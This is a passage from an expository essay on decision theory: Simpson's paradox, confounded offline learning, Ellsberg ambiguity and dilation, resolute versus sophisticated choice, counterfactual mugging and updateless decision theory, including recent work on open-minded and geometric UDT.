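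where do(f) means that the agent brings f about, as opposed to merely finding that f has happened. Keyhole patients are more likely to have small stones, but assigning a patient to keyhole surgery leaves the size of the stones alone. The principle therefore applies to the surgeon's decision. (It is a further question what to do when an agent's own choice is evidence about the state, and J. Dmitri Gallow has argued that keeping the principle there makes the agent's ranking unstable.)

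A game devised by the mathematician Colin Blyth in 1972, adapted here to the hospital records, shows the difference. The player names a treatment, draws records at random until one with that treatment turns up, and wins a dollar if the treatment succeeded. Naming keyhole surgery wins 82.6 per cent of the time and naming open surgery wins 78 per cent, so the player should name keyhole surgery. Yet open surgery wins more often among both small-stone and large-stone records. The causal principle doesn't apply here because naming keyhole surgery rather than open surgery raises the probability of drawing a small-stone record from 25 to 77 per cent. The surgeon, using the same table, should rank the two treatments in the opposite order.

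### Learning from logged actions

An agent that ranks actions from a log of what others did and how it turned out can get the ranking wrong, even with a large log, if the log leaves out the reason for each choice. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the general problem, in which a past decision-maker may have acted on information the learner cannot see, so the logged relation between action and reward may not be the effect of the action.

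Splitting the log into finer groups does not always help. Suppose the rows of the kidney-stone table instead recorded each patient's blood pressure after treatment, with all the numbers unchanged, and doctors had assigned the treatments at random. A treatment might then work partly by changing blood pressure. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would leave out that part of its benefit, so the overall rates would be the right guide.

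*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives a rule, the back-door criterion, for deciding whether to split the data. With one extra variable, the agent should split the data by that variable if the action does not affect it and if splitting blocks every non-causal connection that runs into the action. Stone size meets both conditions, because it influenced the doctors' choice and the outcome. Blood pressure measured after treatment does not, because the treatment affects it. Pearl also constructs a model with five extra variables in which an agent that always trusts its most detailed table can reverse its ranking each time it splits the data by another variable. The correct answer in that model alternates between the coarser and the finer table.

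Reversals of this kind occur in commercial data. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) examined 4,000 pages of results from Microsoft's search engine Bing, each with at least two advertisements above the results, to find out whether the second advertisement did better below one that users were likely to click. The second advertisement received clicks on 7.5 per cent of pages where the system gave the top advertisement a high click probability, and on 6.2 per cent of the others. But when they split the pages by the system's estimate for the second advertisement, the order reversed in both groups. Where that estimate was low, the second advertisement received clicks on 4.8 per cent of pages with a high estimate for the top advertisement and 5.1 per cent of the others. Where it was high, the figures were 15.6 and 18.1 per cent.

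Bottou and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people who search with a purchase in mind click more on every advertisement, but add that a variable nobody has thought of could reverse the conclusion again. Random assignment avoids the problem because a coin toss is unrelated to every confounder, known or unknown, but it is slow and expensive. A typical experiment on the advertising system took a couple of months, and Bottou and colleagues doubted that anyone could randomise users and advertisers at the same time.

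A learning program can pick up a false ranking by watching an expert. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the video game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth. Their expert program could see the whole screen and tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner and couldn't return it. The learner saw the same games with the opponent masked, so centre shots looked much better to it than they were. Standard value-learning networks trained on these recordings never learned to play effectively, and they did worse than if they had learned directly with the same restricted view.

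Li and colleagues address this problem by estimating the least that each action could be worth. Their method uses the recorded results for the share of cases in which the expert took the action, and assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst next situation for the rest. They report that a network trained this way consistently outperformed the standard one across twelve games with confounded recordings.

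Suppose the agent has the kidney-stone records but not the stone sizes. Half the patients had keyhole surgery, and it succeeded for 82.6 per cent of them. Had everyone received it, the success rate would have been between 41.3 per cent, if it failed for all the other patients, and 91.3 per cent, if it succeeded for all of them. For open surgery the range is 39 to 89 per cent. The corrected rates, 77.9 per cent for keyhole surgery and 83.3 per cent for open surgery, lie well inside these ranges, but the ranges overlap so much that the agent can't tell from the records alone which treatment is better. An agent that chose the treatment with the higher minimum would still choose keyhole surgery, which has the lower corrected rate, so this kind of caution guarantees a minimum success rate but not the correct ranking.

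### An urn with unknown proportions

In all these cases, correcting an error removes the foreseeable reversal. But some agents face such a reversal even though they make no error by their own standards. These agents have imprecise probabilities (beliefs represented by a set of probability functions), and they judge each action by its worst case in that set.

Daniel Ellsberg published the standard example in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and each bet pays 100 dollars if it wins. The agent considers every mixture possible, from no black balls to 60. When she learns something about the ball, she applies Bayes' rule to each mixture separately. The table gives each bet's lowest probability of winning.

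| Bet | Before any news | After "not yellow" | After "yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |

At first she prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", because 60 of the 90 balls are certain to win the first bet and only 30 are certain to win the second. Then someone looks at the ball and tells her whether it is yellow. If it isn't, "black or yellow" wins only on black, and there may be no black balls, so she now prefers "red or yellow". If it is yellow, both bets win and she is indifferent. Either way, she no longer prefers "black or yellow". If "red or yellow" paid an extra 10 dollars on yellow, she would strictly prefer it in that case too, and her preference would reverse whichever answer she heard.

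After "not yellow", her worst case is an urn with no black balls. That possibility didn't trouble her before the news, because such an urn has 60 yellow balls and her bet would win on those. Once she learns that the ball is not yellow, her bet can no longer win that way, and she would lose if the urn had no black balls. Good's averaging step fails for the same reason, because a different mixture may be the worst one before and after the news, so each bet's worst case beforehand is not an average of its worst cases afterwards.

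She also violates P2 before she receives any information. She prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, but adding a prize for yellow to both bets reverses her preference. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) notes that worst-case preferences violate P2 in general.

### Information that makes beliefs less precise

Receiving news can also make an agent's beliefs vaguer, no matter what the news is. The statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in 1993.

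Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and draws a card from a pack of red and black cards in unknown proportion. The agent will learn only whether the two match, where heads matches red and tails matches black. Let r be the unknown probability of a red card. Then

P(heads given a match) = (r/2) / (r/2 + (1 − r)/2) = r,

and by the same calculation the probability of heads given a mismatch is 1 − r. Since r could be anything from 0 to 1, her probability for heads goes from exactly one half to the whole range from 0 to 1, whichever answer she hears.

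Before the answer, a bet paying 100 dollars on heads was worth 50 dollars to her, so she preferred it to a certain 40. After either answer, the bet's worst-case value is zero, so she prefers the 40. This reversal looks absurd because neither answer seems to be evidence about the coin. Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that the answer ties the coin to the card, and she knows nothing about the card. That may explain her state of mind after the answer, but her new preference still conflicts with her earlier one, which she could have predicted she would abandon.

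### Four ways to respond

*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) observes that models of ambiguity, economists' term for uncertainty without definite probabilities, typically violate dynamic consistency. Economists have proposed several remedies, but each gives up something its critics want to keep.

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider restrict the set of probabilities the agent may start with. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) reports that they proved worst-case preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if this set is rectangular. A set is rectangular if combining any of its probabilities for the news with any of its conditional probabilities after each piece of news always gives a result that is also in the set. The urn set is not rectangular. It includes a mixture with no yellow balls and another with no black balls. Combining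 "yellow is impossible" from the first with "given not yellow, black is impossible" from the second makes red certain, which is outside the set because the agent knows that only a third of the balls are red.

If she adds all such combinations, her probability for red ranges from 1/9 to 1. The worst case for "black or yellow" falls to zero, so she prefers "red or yellow" from the start and no longer reverses. But this removes the preference that the model was meant to accommodate, and her beliefs no longer reflect her knowledge that red has a probability of one third. The set she needs also depends on what news she expects, so two people with the same knowledge of the urn may have to start with different beliefs.

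In a 2007 paper, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff keep the initial beliefs and let the update depend on the plan. The agent who chose "black or yellow" might, on learning "not yellow", keep only the mixtures with at least 30 black balls. Black then has a worst-case probability of 1/2 and red has one of 1/3, so she stays with her plan. Suppose a second agent, with the same initial beliefs, had to choose between plain bets on red and black. She chose red, and after "not yellow" she updates in a way that keeps red ahead. The two agents have the same evidence and can win on the same colours, but one favours black and the other red. Their choices depend on their earlier plans as well as on what can still happen, so this response gives up forward-looking choice.

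Marciano Siniscalchi (2011) accepts the reversal and has the agent plan around it. The agent predicts what she will want after each piece of news, then picks the best plan that she will actually carry out. This is one of several general methods for choosing in sequence. In the urn case, she foresees switching to red after "not yellow". If she will hear the news and be free to switch, she in effect holds "red or yellow", with a worst-case value of about 33 dollars. If she can stay ignorant, she can keep "black or yellow", worth about 67. She should therefore be willing to pay up to 33 dollars not to hear a free and accurate report, which is how Good's theorem fails for agents with imprecise probabilities.

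Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2009) regard such payments as absurd and reject the preferences that lead to them. They suggest that people who avoid the unknown bet are misapplying a habit that serves them well in ordinary life, where whoever offers a bet may have rigged the odds. An agent who accepts this view assigns a single probability to each colour, perhaps one third, and her reversals disappear. But she must now choose an exact probability for black without evidence for one figure over another, and choosing 0.34 instead of 0.33 will make her prefer black to red.

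*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* offers a compromise, a weaker form of dynamic consistency that covers only comparisons with a sure outcome, on the grounds that an agent may feel confident about those even when she struggles to compare two uncertain bets. This permits some foreseeable reversals between uncertain bets, including the one in the urn example.

How much these drawbacks matter depends on the task. A rectangular set is easier to accept when the agent has no firm probabilities that the set would contradict, and anticipating reversals is easier to accept when she can decline or delay information with little loss. Nobody has found a remedy that keeps the Ellsberg preferences, forward-looking choice and dynamic consistency together for this urn, because if choice is forward-looking and both bets pay the same prize on yellow, an agent who prefers red to black after learning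 "not yellow" cannot consistently have planned to bet on black.

### Rebuilding uncertainty from fresh data

The agent at the urn updates each probability in her original set. Many practical systems instead compute a new best estimate as data arrive and put a new margin of error around it, so the set they use tomorrow may not be an updated version of today's set. *The Price of Relearning* (Yanç, 2026), a theoretical preprint, shows that rebuilding the set this way can cause reversals of its own.

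In his example, the state is either high or low. The agent's best estimate of the probability of "high" is 0.5, but she allows for anything from 0.3 to 0.7. She will see a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time, then choose between a safe payoff of 0.3 and a risky option that pays 1 if the state is high and −1 if it is low. She judges the risky option by its worst case.

Suppose the signal is favourable. Updating every probability in the original range by Bayes' rule gives a new range from about 0.632 to 0.903. The worst case for the risky option is then 0.632 − 0.368, or about 0.263, so the safe payoff is better. If she instead discards the old range and draws a new one from 0.7 to 0.9, around her updated estimate of 0.8, the worst case is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. She therefore takes the risk, although she had planned to choose the safe payoff after a favourable signal.

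Before the signal arrives, the agent's original range gives the plan of gambling after good news a worst-case value of 0.286, compared with 0.3 for always playing safe. Yanç calls the welfare loss caused by later reconstruction the "price of relearning". The loss is small here, and the agent reverses only if the signal is favourable. But she can foresee exactly when she will reverse, and the reversal is not caused by a mistake in applying Bayes' rule or a change in her values.

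The cause is easier to see in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For two states, Bayes' rule adds the same amount to the log-odds of every probability in the range, so the range moves without changing its width. The original range is about 1.69 wide both before and after the signal. The rebuilt range is only about 1.35 wide, so the agent has become less cautious than her earlier self would have been with the same evidence.

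The conflict is hard to avoid because the purpose of rebuilding a range is often to have it narrow as data accumulate. Yanç proves that if evidence can be arbitrarily weak and can bear on every comparison between the hypotheses, no continuous rule can keep some ambiguity, agree exactly with updating the original set, and also shrink towards a single probability strictly between 0 and 1. These conditions may not hold when an agent receives only a few fixed kinds of signal.

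Yanç applies the idea to a retailer that keeps revising its estimate of demand. Rebuilding the range can lead the retailer to lower its price. In his model, the lower price makes sales less informative about demand, so the retailer stays uncertain and rebuilds the range again. He uses retail scanner data to set a realistic scale for this effect but doesn't claim that the data show it occurring. An agent can avoid the reversal by keeping the width of its range fixed in log-odds as it learns, but it then has to keep its initial caution however much evidence it collects.

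## Whether to carry out a plan after learning something new

If the agent at the urn keeps her imprecise beliefs, she can foresee that hearing "not yellow" will make her want to abandon her best plan, and she has to decide what to do about it. With a prize of 100 dollars, that plan is to hold "black or yellow" until the draw, which has a worst-case value of 66.7 dollars. If she switches on hearing "not yellow", the worst-case value falls to 33.3 dollars.

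### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A naive agent always follows her current ranking and plans without asking whether she will keep to the plan. She chooses "black or yellow", then switches to "red or yellow" when she hears "not yellow". A trader can profit from this whatever the colour of the ball. Suppose the agent starts with a ticket for "red or yellow". She pays a dollar to exchange it for "black or yellow", because the exchange doubles her worst-case chance of winning. If the ball is yellow, both tickets win and she has wasted the dollar. If it isn't, she pays a second dollar to get her first ticket back, and has wasted two.

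Philosophers often treat a loss of this kind as evidence of irrationality. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, assumes that an ideally rational agent who cares only about her wealth would not knowingly and avoidably make trades that are certain to reduce it. In his example, a man spends 90 cents on a ticket that pays a dollar if he once went to school. He then builds an exact duplicate of himself, becomes unsure which of the two he is, and sells the ticket back for 60 cents. Schwarz blames the man's beliefs, since his goals are coherent and both trades maximise expected utility. The fault in the urn case is harder to identify, because it could be the agent's dislike of unknown odds, her failure to look ahead, or her failure to stick to her plan.

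As Siniscalchi recommends, a sophisticated agent plans around her later choices by working backwards from the last one she might face. She refuses the trader's first exchange because she foresees that it would lead her back to the same ticket with less money. She would pay a notary up to 33.3 dollars to lock up a "black or yellow" ticket until the draw, the same amount she would pay not to hear the news. Ulysses made a sophisticated choice when he had his crew tie him to the mast.

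A resolute agent adopts the plan worth 66.7 dollars and carries it out without needing a notary to hold her to it. The difficulty is that after she hears "not yellow", she keeps a ticket whose worst case is now zero and turns down a free offer of one whose worst case is 33.3 dollars.

The sophisticated agent predicts her later choice, while the resolute agent assumes she can settle it now. Which approach is better depends partly on psychology, because an agent who can't stick to a plan gains nothing by planning as if she could.

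### Hammond's argument for expected utility

In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), the economist Peter Hammond derived the conclusion that a rational agent maximises expected utility from requirements on sequential choice that seem modest. In an ordinary decision tree, such an agent has no conflict between her plan and her later ranking of actions.

The central step compares two decisions. In the first, the agent learns whether an event E has happened. If E has happened, the agent chooses between A and B. Otherwise, it gets C. In the second, the agent chooses between "A if E, otherwise C" and "B if E, otherwise C" before learning whether E has happened.

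Hammond requires her choice to be forward-looking. Once E has happened, C is out of reach, so she should choose between A and B as she would if C had never been on offer. He also requires that only consequences matter. The two decisions offer the same plans with the same consequences, so she should end up with the same plan in both. It follows that replacing C with a different prize, D, can't change how she ranks the two gambles in advance.

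When the probability of E is unknown, this conclusion is Savage's axiom P2. When E has a known probability p, it is the independence axiom of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which says that an agent that prefers A to B must also prefer a p chance of A to a p chance of B if the gambles are otherwise the same. Hammond used similar trees with more options to show that the agent's preferences must also be complete and transitive. If we also assume that tiny changes in probability don't cause jumps in preference, the agent must maximize expected utility.

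In the urn example, E is "not yellow", A is a prize on red, B is a prize on black, and C is the prize, if any, on yellow. The agent's ranking of red and black depends on C, so she must violate one of Hammond's requirements. If she is naive, she doesn't follow her plan. If she is sophisticated, she chooses "black or yellow" when she must decide before the news but ends up with "red or yellow" when she can choose afterwards, although the same plans are available in both cases. If she is resolute, the prize on yellow still influences her choice after she learns that the ball isn't yellow.

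### Machina's and McClennen's replies

The economist Mark Machina rejected the requirement that choices be forward-looking in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989). In his version of Diamond's coin-toss example, a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her children, Abigail or Benjamin, gets a treat. Abigail wins, and Benjamin demands another toss. His mother refuses because he has already had his chance.

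On Machina's account, the agent should keep evaluating her options as parts of the whole gamble she started with. After learning E, she chooses A over B if and only if she preferred "A if E, otherwise C" to "B if E, otherwise C". This guarantees that she carries out her plan. The agent at the urn keeps "black or yellow" after hearing "not yellow", because it was the better ticket when yellow was still possible.

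The mother's refusal is easy to accept because Benjamin has already had a fair chance at the treat and can't claim another. But a defender of Hammond can include the toss in the outcome. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" then differs from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her", so the mother can consider only future outcomes and still refuse to toss again. There is no natural way to redescribe the urn outcomes like this. The chance of yellow protected the agent against an urn with no black balls, but it no longer does so when she decides whether to switch. Machina's rule makes her consistent but gives her little reason to care about the prize she can no longer win.

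The philosopher Edward McClennen gave a more practical defence of resolve in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He compared how well different methods of choice turn out by the agent's own standards. The sophisticated agent either ends up with a worst case of 33.3 dollars or pays somebody to restrain her, while the resolute agent gets 66.7 dollars and pays nothing. McClennen concluded that an agent who judges methods of choice by their results should see her earlier and later selves as partners in a joint plan, each doing her part.

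However, the advantage exists only from the earlier point of view. After "not yellow", the later self gains nothing by carrying out the plan and gives up a better worst case. McClennen needs the plan itself to give her a reason to act, which a forward-looking agent denies. His comparison is a good argument for wanting to be resolute, but he needs a further argument to show that she is right to turn down the exchange when the time comes.

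### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have a parallel dispute about how predicted failings affect what someone ought to do. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced the standard example in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and is able to write the review, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, someone less qualified will write an adequate review. Suppose his review would be worth 10, the other reviewer's 6, and no review 0.

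Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, hold that he ought to decline. They judge each option by what would actually happen if he chose it, and declining leads to 6 while accepting leads to 0. Possibilists, such as Fred Feldman and Michael Zimmerman, hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. In their view, predicting that he will fail to meet an obligation doesn't release him from it.

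Actualism does seem too lenient. The professor's laziness excuses him from work that a conscientious colleague would have to take on. Jackson and Pargetter can still criticise him, because they agree that he ought to accept and write. But they also hold that he ought not to accept. This breaks a rule of standard deontic logic, the formal theory of obligation, that if someone ought to do A and B, he ought to do A. Possibilism keeps the rule, but if the professor follows its advice and accepts, then procrastinates as predicted, he brings about the worst of the three outcomes.

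On Douglas Portmore's view, securitism, what the professor ought to do depends on what he can secure now. He ought to accept if forming a firm intention today would lead him to write the review, and decline if he would put off the work whatever he resolved today. This seems the most useful answer for an agent making a plan, because it replaces a general dispute about obligation with a factual question about how much the agent controls its later choices.

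The actualist's advice matches sophisticated choice. Possibilism only partly resembles resolute choice, because a resolute agent carries out the plan, whereas a possibilist tells the professor to accept even though he won't follow through. The professor's case also differs from the urn case because he learns nothing new between accepting and failing. He will presumably regret his delay, while the agent who switches to "red or yellow" acts on a standard she endorses.

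### Counterfactual mugging

An agent with a single probability function and fixed utilities avoids the conflict at the urn, but she can still face one if somebody rewards her for what she would have done in a situation that didn't arise. Vladimir Nesov described the best-known case, counterfactual mugging, in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for 100 dollars. If the coin lands heads, it gives her 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor explains these rules and asks for the money.

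Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950 dollars,

and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. Once she knows that the coin landed tails, paying loses 100 dollars and gains nothing. Her values are the same and she has updated correctly, yet the ranking has reversed. Hammond's argument and the equivalence between dynamic consistency and Bayesian updating both assume that what the agent does in one branch of the tree makes no difference to what she receives in another. Here it does, because her reward on heads depends on her choice on tails.

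A sophisticated agent who cannot bind herself predicts that she will refuse to pay, so the game is worth nothing to her. Before the toss, she would pay up to 4,950 dollars for a device that would force her to hand over the 100 dollars. An updateless agent pays without the device because she follows the plan that was best before she learned how the coin landed.

Wei Dai proposed this approach, updateless decision theory (UDT), in 2009. It resembles resolute choice, in which an agent carries out a plan she has already made, but an updateless agent follows the plan she would have made, even if she first hears of the game after the coin has landed. She still learns from experience in the ordinary sense, since her plan can include taking an umbrella if she sees rain, but she continues to give weight to possibilities that the news has ruled out.

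### For and against paying

The argument for paying is that agents who would pay do better on average than agents who would refuse. If a thousand agents who would pay each play once, about five hundred receive 10,000 dollars each and the rest lose 100 dollars each. A thousand who would refuse get nothing. Before the toss, every agent that the predictor later asks for money would have wanted to be one that pays. An agent that could rewrite its own decision rule would have made itself pay, so an agent that updates uses a rule it would want to replace. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe this standard as what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, point.

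The agent may also have a reason to pay that doesn't require updateless choice. Suppose the predictor bases its prediction on a simulation of the agent in which the coin lands tails. When she hears "tails", she can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. If she thinks each is equally likely and cares about the real agent's money, paying costs 100 dollars if she is real and brings in 10,000 if she is the simulation, so its expected value is again 4,950.

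Cooper and colleagues examine this way of reasoning for a broad class of problems that involve predictors and similar agents. They prove that, under certain conditions, it can lead an agent who considers only the causal effects of her actions to the plan that was best in advance. But if a tiny change in her probability of choosing an action can abruptly change how others respond, then in some problems no reasonable belief about which copy she is will reliably lead her to that plan. She also has less reason to think that she might be a simulation if the predictor works from, for example, her past behaviour.

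Opponents of paying argue that she knows the coin landed tails and that handing over the money will bring about nothing she wants. The advantage of being someone who pays was a reason to become such a person before the toss, but it isn't obviously a reason to pay now. Similarly, someone with a reputation for taking revenge whatever the consequences may deter attackers, but that doesn't make the revenge sensible once an attack has happened.

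Anyone who appeals to an earlier point of view must also choose which one. Paying was the better plan only if the agent gave heads a probability above 100/10,100, or about 1 per cent. Earlier still, the agent might have thought itself just as likely to meet a predictor who rewards people for refusing. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* notes that updateless decision theorists disagree about how far back to go. The strongest version of the view goes back to before the agent existed and assumes no knowledge of the universe except perhaps what pure reason could establish.

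*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes that the reason to follow such advice comes from outside decision theory and is something like cooperation with one's past self. This makes the verdict easier to accept but doesn't explain why someone should cooperate with a past self who never considered the game.

Both sides agree that the agent should bind herself before the toss if she can. They disagree only about an agent who hears of the game too late, or who knew of it but had no way to bind herself. An agent who knew of the game at least had a chance to plan to pay, but one who heard too late would have to defer to a plan she never made, and the argument from results alone doesn't show that she should.

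### When the plan left something out

The mugging assumes that the earlier plan took account of everything relevant. Real plans often don't, because nobody thinks of every possibility. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count an agent as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. An agent therefore has limited awareness if she overlooks a familiar possibility or lacks the concepts to think of a new one. Awareness growth occurs when she becomes aware of such a possibility.

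One of their examples is a conservationist who wants to eradicate the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it or continue to uproot the plants by hand. As she sees it, everything depends on whether the moth will eat the pear. It doesn't occur to her that the moth might attack native plants instead. (Australia did release such a moth in the 1920s, and it did destroy the cactus, but some other imported pest controls ended badly.)

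Suppose she plans to release a second batch of moths if the pear starts to die. The pear does start to die, but she also finds larvae on native plants, a possibility she had not considered. She would be foolish to release the second batch just because the plan was best given the possibilities she had considered. She also can't simply ask what she would have planned if she had thought of this possibility, because the answer depends on how probable she would have considered it.

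An agent who replaces her whole model of the world when it fails a statistical test, and abandons her plan as a result, violates Bayes' rule. A bookmaker could then offer her a series of bets that guarantees her a loss. But *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2012) shows that the guaranteed losses are small if the agent almost always follows Bayes' rule and rarely changes her model.

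An agent's decision whether to carry out a plan matters more when other agents are trying to predict it. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin examined this problem because they feared that advanced AI systems might commit too early. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly commits to going straight can force the other to swerve, so each has a reason to commit first, even before thinking properly.

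In this version, Alice faces a predictor that moves first but foresees how she will respond. She gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she goes straight, −1 if it goes straight and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. If she plans to go straight whatever happens, an ordinary predictor foresees this and swerves, so she gets 0. If she plans to swerve when it goes straight, it goes straight and she gets −1. Her best plan against an ordinary predictor is therefore never to swerve.

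But there might also be a "crazy" predictor that goes straight no matter what Alice plans. If p is the prior probability of this type, a plan never to swerve is worth −10p. A plan to swerve when necessary is worth −1, because both types will then go straight. Alice should plan to swerve if p is above 0.1.

Suppose that Alice has never thought of the crazy type. She plans never to swerve, sees the predictor come straight at her, which she had considered impossible, and only then realises that it might be crazy. If she is "closed-minded", she ignores the new possibility and goes straight. If she is forward-looking, she swerves immediately, because the predictor has already made its move and she now gets −1 if she swerves and −10 if she goes straight.

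Macé and colleagues propose that she be "open-minded". She asks what prior probability she should have given the crazy type had she been aware of it, then follows the best plan for that prior. If her answer is one half, going straight is worth −5 and she swerves. If it is 0.05, going straight is worth −0.5 and she stays on course, even though she can see the other car coming and an ordinary predictor would have swerved. Her choice is updateless because, although becoming aware of the crazy type changes her prior, she doesn't treat the sight of the approaching car as evidence about which type she faces.

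### The price of an open mind

An ordinary predictor can exploit an open-minded agent. It may foresee that if it goes straight, Alice will suspect it is the crazy type and swerve, so it can go straight on purpose. She then gets −1, although she would have got 0 from the same predictor if she had been too stubborn to reconsider.

Macé and colleagues show that in general no agent can both avoid such exploitation and follow the plan that looks best from its more aware point of view. They describe a second kind of open-minded agent that goes back to its old plan whenever a revision would let someone exploit it, but they prefer the first kind. In this game, Alice does no worse than she would have with full awareness. If she had known about both types from the start and given the crazy one a probability above 0.1, she would have planned to swerve, and the ordinary predictor would still have gone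 straight.

This is a good answer if she arrives at the right prior, but a weaker one if her opponents can influence what she becomes aware of and how seriously she takes it. They would then have a reason to do outlandish things so that she revises her prior in their favour. Instead of racing to commit first, agents could end up racing to influence which possibilities others consider. The proposal also leaves open how an agent should set a prior for possibilities it has just discovered.

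Macé and colleagues acknowledge that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to stop reconsidering its plan. Constant reconsideration takes computing power, and the agent may expect to acquire beliefs or preferences that it doesn't currently endorse. Other agents may also find a fixed plan easier to simulate, which makes it more effective as a commitment.

An agent can't avoid the difficulty by learning everything and deciding afterwards which facts to use. If that decision depends on the facts, an opponent who can predict it can still exploit the agent. If it doesn't, the agent is updateless about those facts. Two updateless agents can also do badly against each other. In a game of Chicken, for example, if each starts out confident that the other will swerve, both commit to going straight and they crash.

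Defenders of updateless choice reply that it never requires an agent to avoid information, because the agent's plan can make its action depend on a fact wherever this is worthwhile according to its prior. That is correct, but the agent has to decide which facts its action should depend on before it knows much about its opponents. Agents with different priors may decide differently, and there is no general reason to expect their plans to be compatible.

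### Can an updateless agent learn?

The AI researcher Abram Demski argues that an updateless agent may fail to act on the truth even if it considered that possibility from the beginning and has gathered overwhelming evidence for it. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (Demski, 2024), he imagines an agent whose prior gives Earth and Lizard World a 50 per cent chance each. The lizards value updating for its own sake and reward any agent whose plan is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth.

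Suppose the lizards' reward is 20,000 dollars. Under the prior, a plan to refuse is then worth 10,000 dollars, and a plan to pay is worth half of 4,950, or 2,475 dollars. The updateless agent will therefore always refuse muggings on Earth, no matter how certain it becomes that it lives there. So the usual claim that updateless agents pay in counterfactual mugging assumes that the prior contains nothing like the lizards. A prior broad enough for an agent to learn about an unfamiliar world will probably contain many such odd possibilities.

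In Demski's other example, the mugging repeats every week, based on the same coin toss. The coin landed tails, and the predictor asks for 100 dollars each week forever. If it had landed heads, the predictor would have paid 10,000 dollars for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails. If money has constant value to the agent, each week's calculation is the same as the first, and an updateless agent never stops paying. Many people who would pay once will hesitate by the hundredth week. They may hesitate even more if the predictor uses a digit of π instead of a coin, because the other outcome was never mathematically possible.

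As a possible remedy, Demski considers an agent that stays updateless about recent information but eventually updates on every fact. An agent that updated after a year's delay would pay about $5,200 in the weekly mugging and then stop. If the predictor tossed a new coin every week, the agent would keep paying, because each toss would still be recent when the predictor asked. Demski uses this example to show how much the standard version of UDT leaves out when it assumes that the agent already knows what problem it faces. He doesn't endorse delayed updating as a strict requirement of rationality.

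The main objection, which Demski puts to himself in a dialogue, is that an agent that updates at all is dynamically inconsistent and would want to rewrite itself to stop. An updateless agent ignores what looks best in its present situation only when it has a good reason to, according to its prior. Demski answers that the prior may be poor, so the reason may not be a good one. In 2024 he also said he knew of no theorem showing that an updateless agent would keep its own method if it could change it.

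*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) weakens the second answer by sketching basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT. The first answer still stands, because an agent can be fully content with its method and still have a bad prior.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

A later essay, *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025), turns the defence into a definite proposal. Its main example is a powerful AI system that gives even odds to humans valuing puppies or rainbows and can find out which within three seconds. If humans value rainbows, filling the universe with them is worth 100. If they value puppies, filling it with puppies is worth 90. Making whatever humans turn out to value is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth 50. In this example, an updateless system does the same thing as one that updates.

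The result changes if people also care about what happens in worlds that aren't real. Suppose people who value rainbows care as much about rainbows in the possible world where humans value puppies as they do about rainbows in their own, and people who value puppies likewise care about puppies in both worlds. Always making rainbows now gives a 50 per cent chance of 200, so it is worth 100 on average. Making what the humans value is still worth only 95. The updateless system therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that humans value puppies.

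Demski's proposal treats the two hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the system does what an agent that updates would do, which is worth 100 if the rainbow hypothesis is true and 90 if the puppy hypothesis is true. It may choose a different plan only if that plan is worth at least as much under both hypotheses, and among such plans it chooses the one with the largest product of the two gains. The rule excludes always making rainbows, because that would reduce the value under the puppy hypothesis from 90 to 0. With these numbers, no plan is worth more under both hypotheses, and the system can simply make what the humans value.

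*Geometric UDT* acknowledges that its method has trouble when two hypotheses have exactly opposite utility functions. Any gain under one is then a loss under the other, so the product of gains can't rise above zero, even if some change would be better under every other hypothesis. A commenter made the more basic objection that if people really care about both worlds equally, they should always make rainbows, because rainbows take fewer resources. On this view, they gain nothing by finding out which world is real. Demski replied that people have true values that they may be unable to state, and that his method protects those values whichever hypothesis is correct. The disagreement is about whether an agent should maximise its expected utility under its stated uncertainty or accept a lower average in return for a guarantee. Someone who chooses the guarantee gives up part of the argument for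 paying in counterfactual mugging, because that argument relied on the average.

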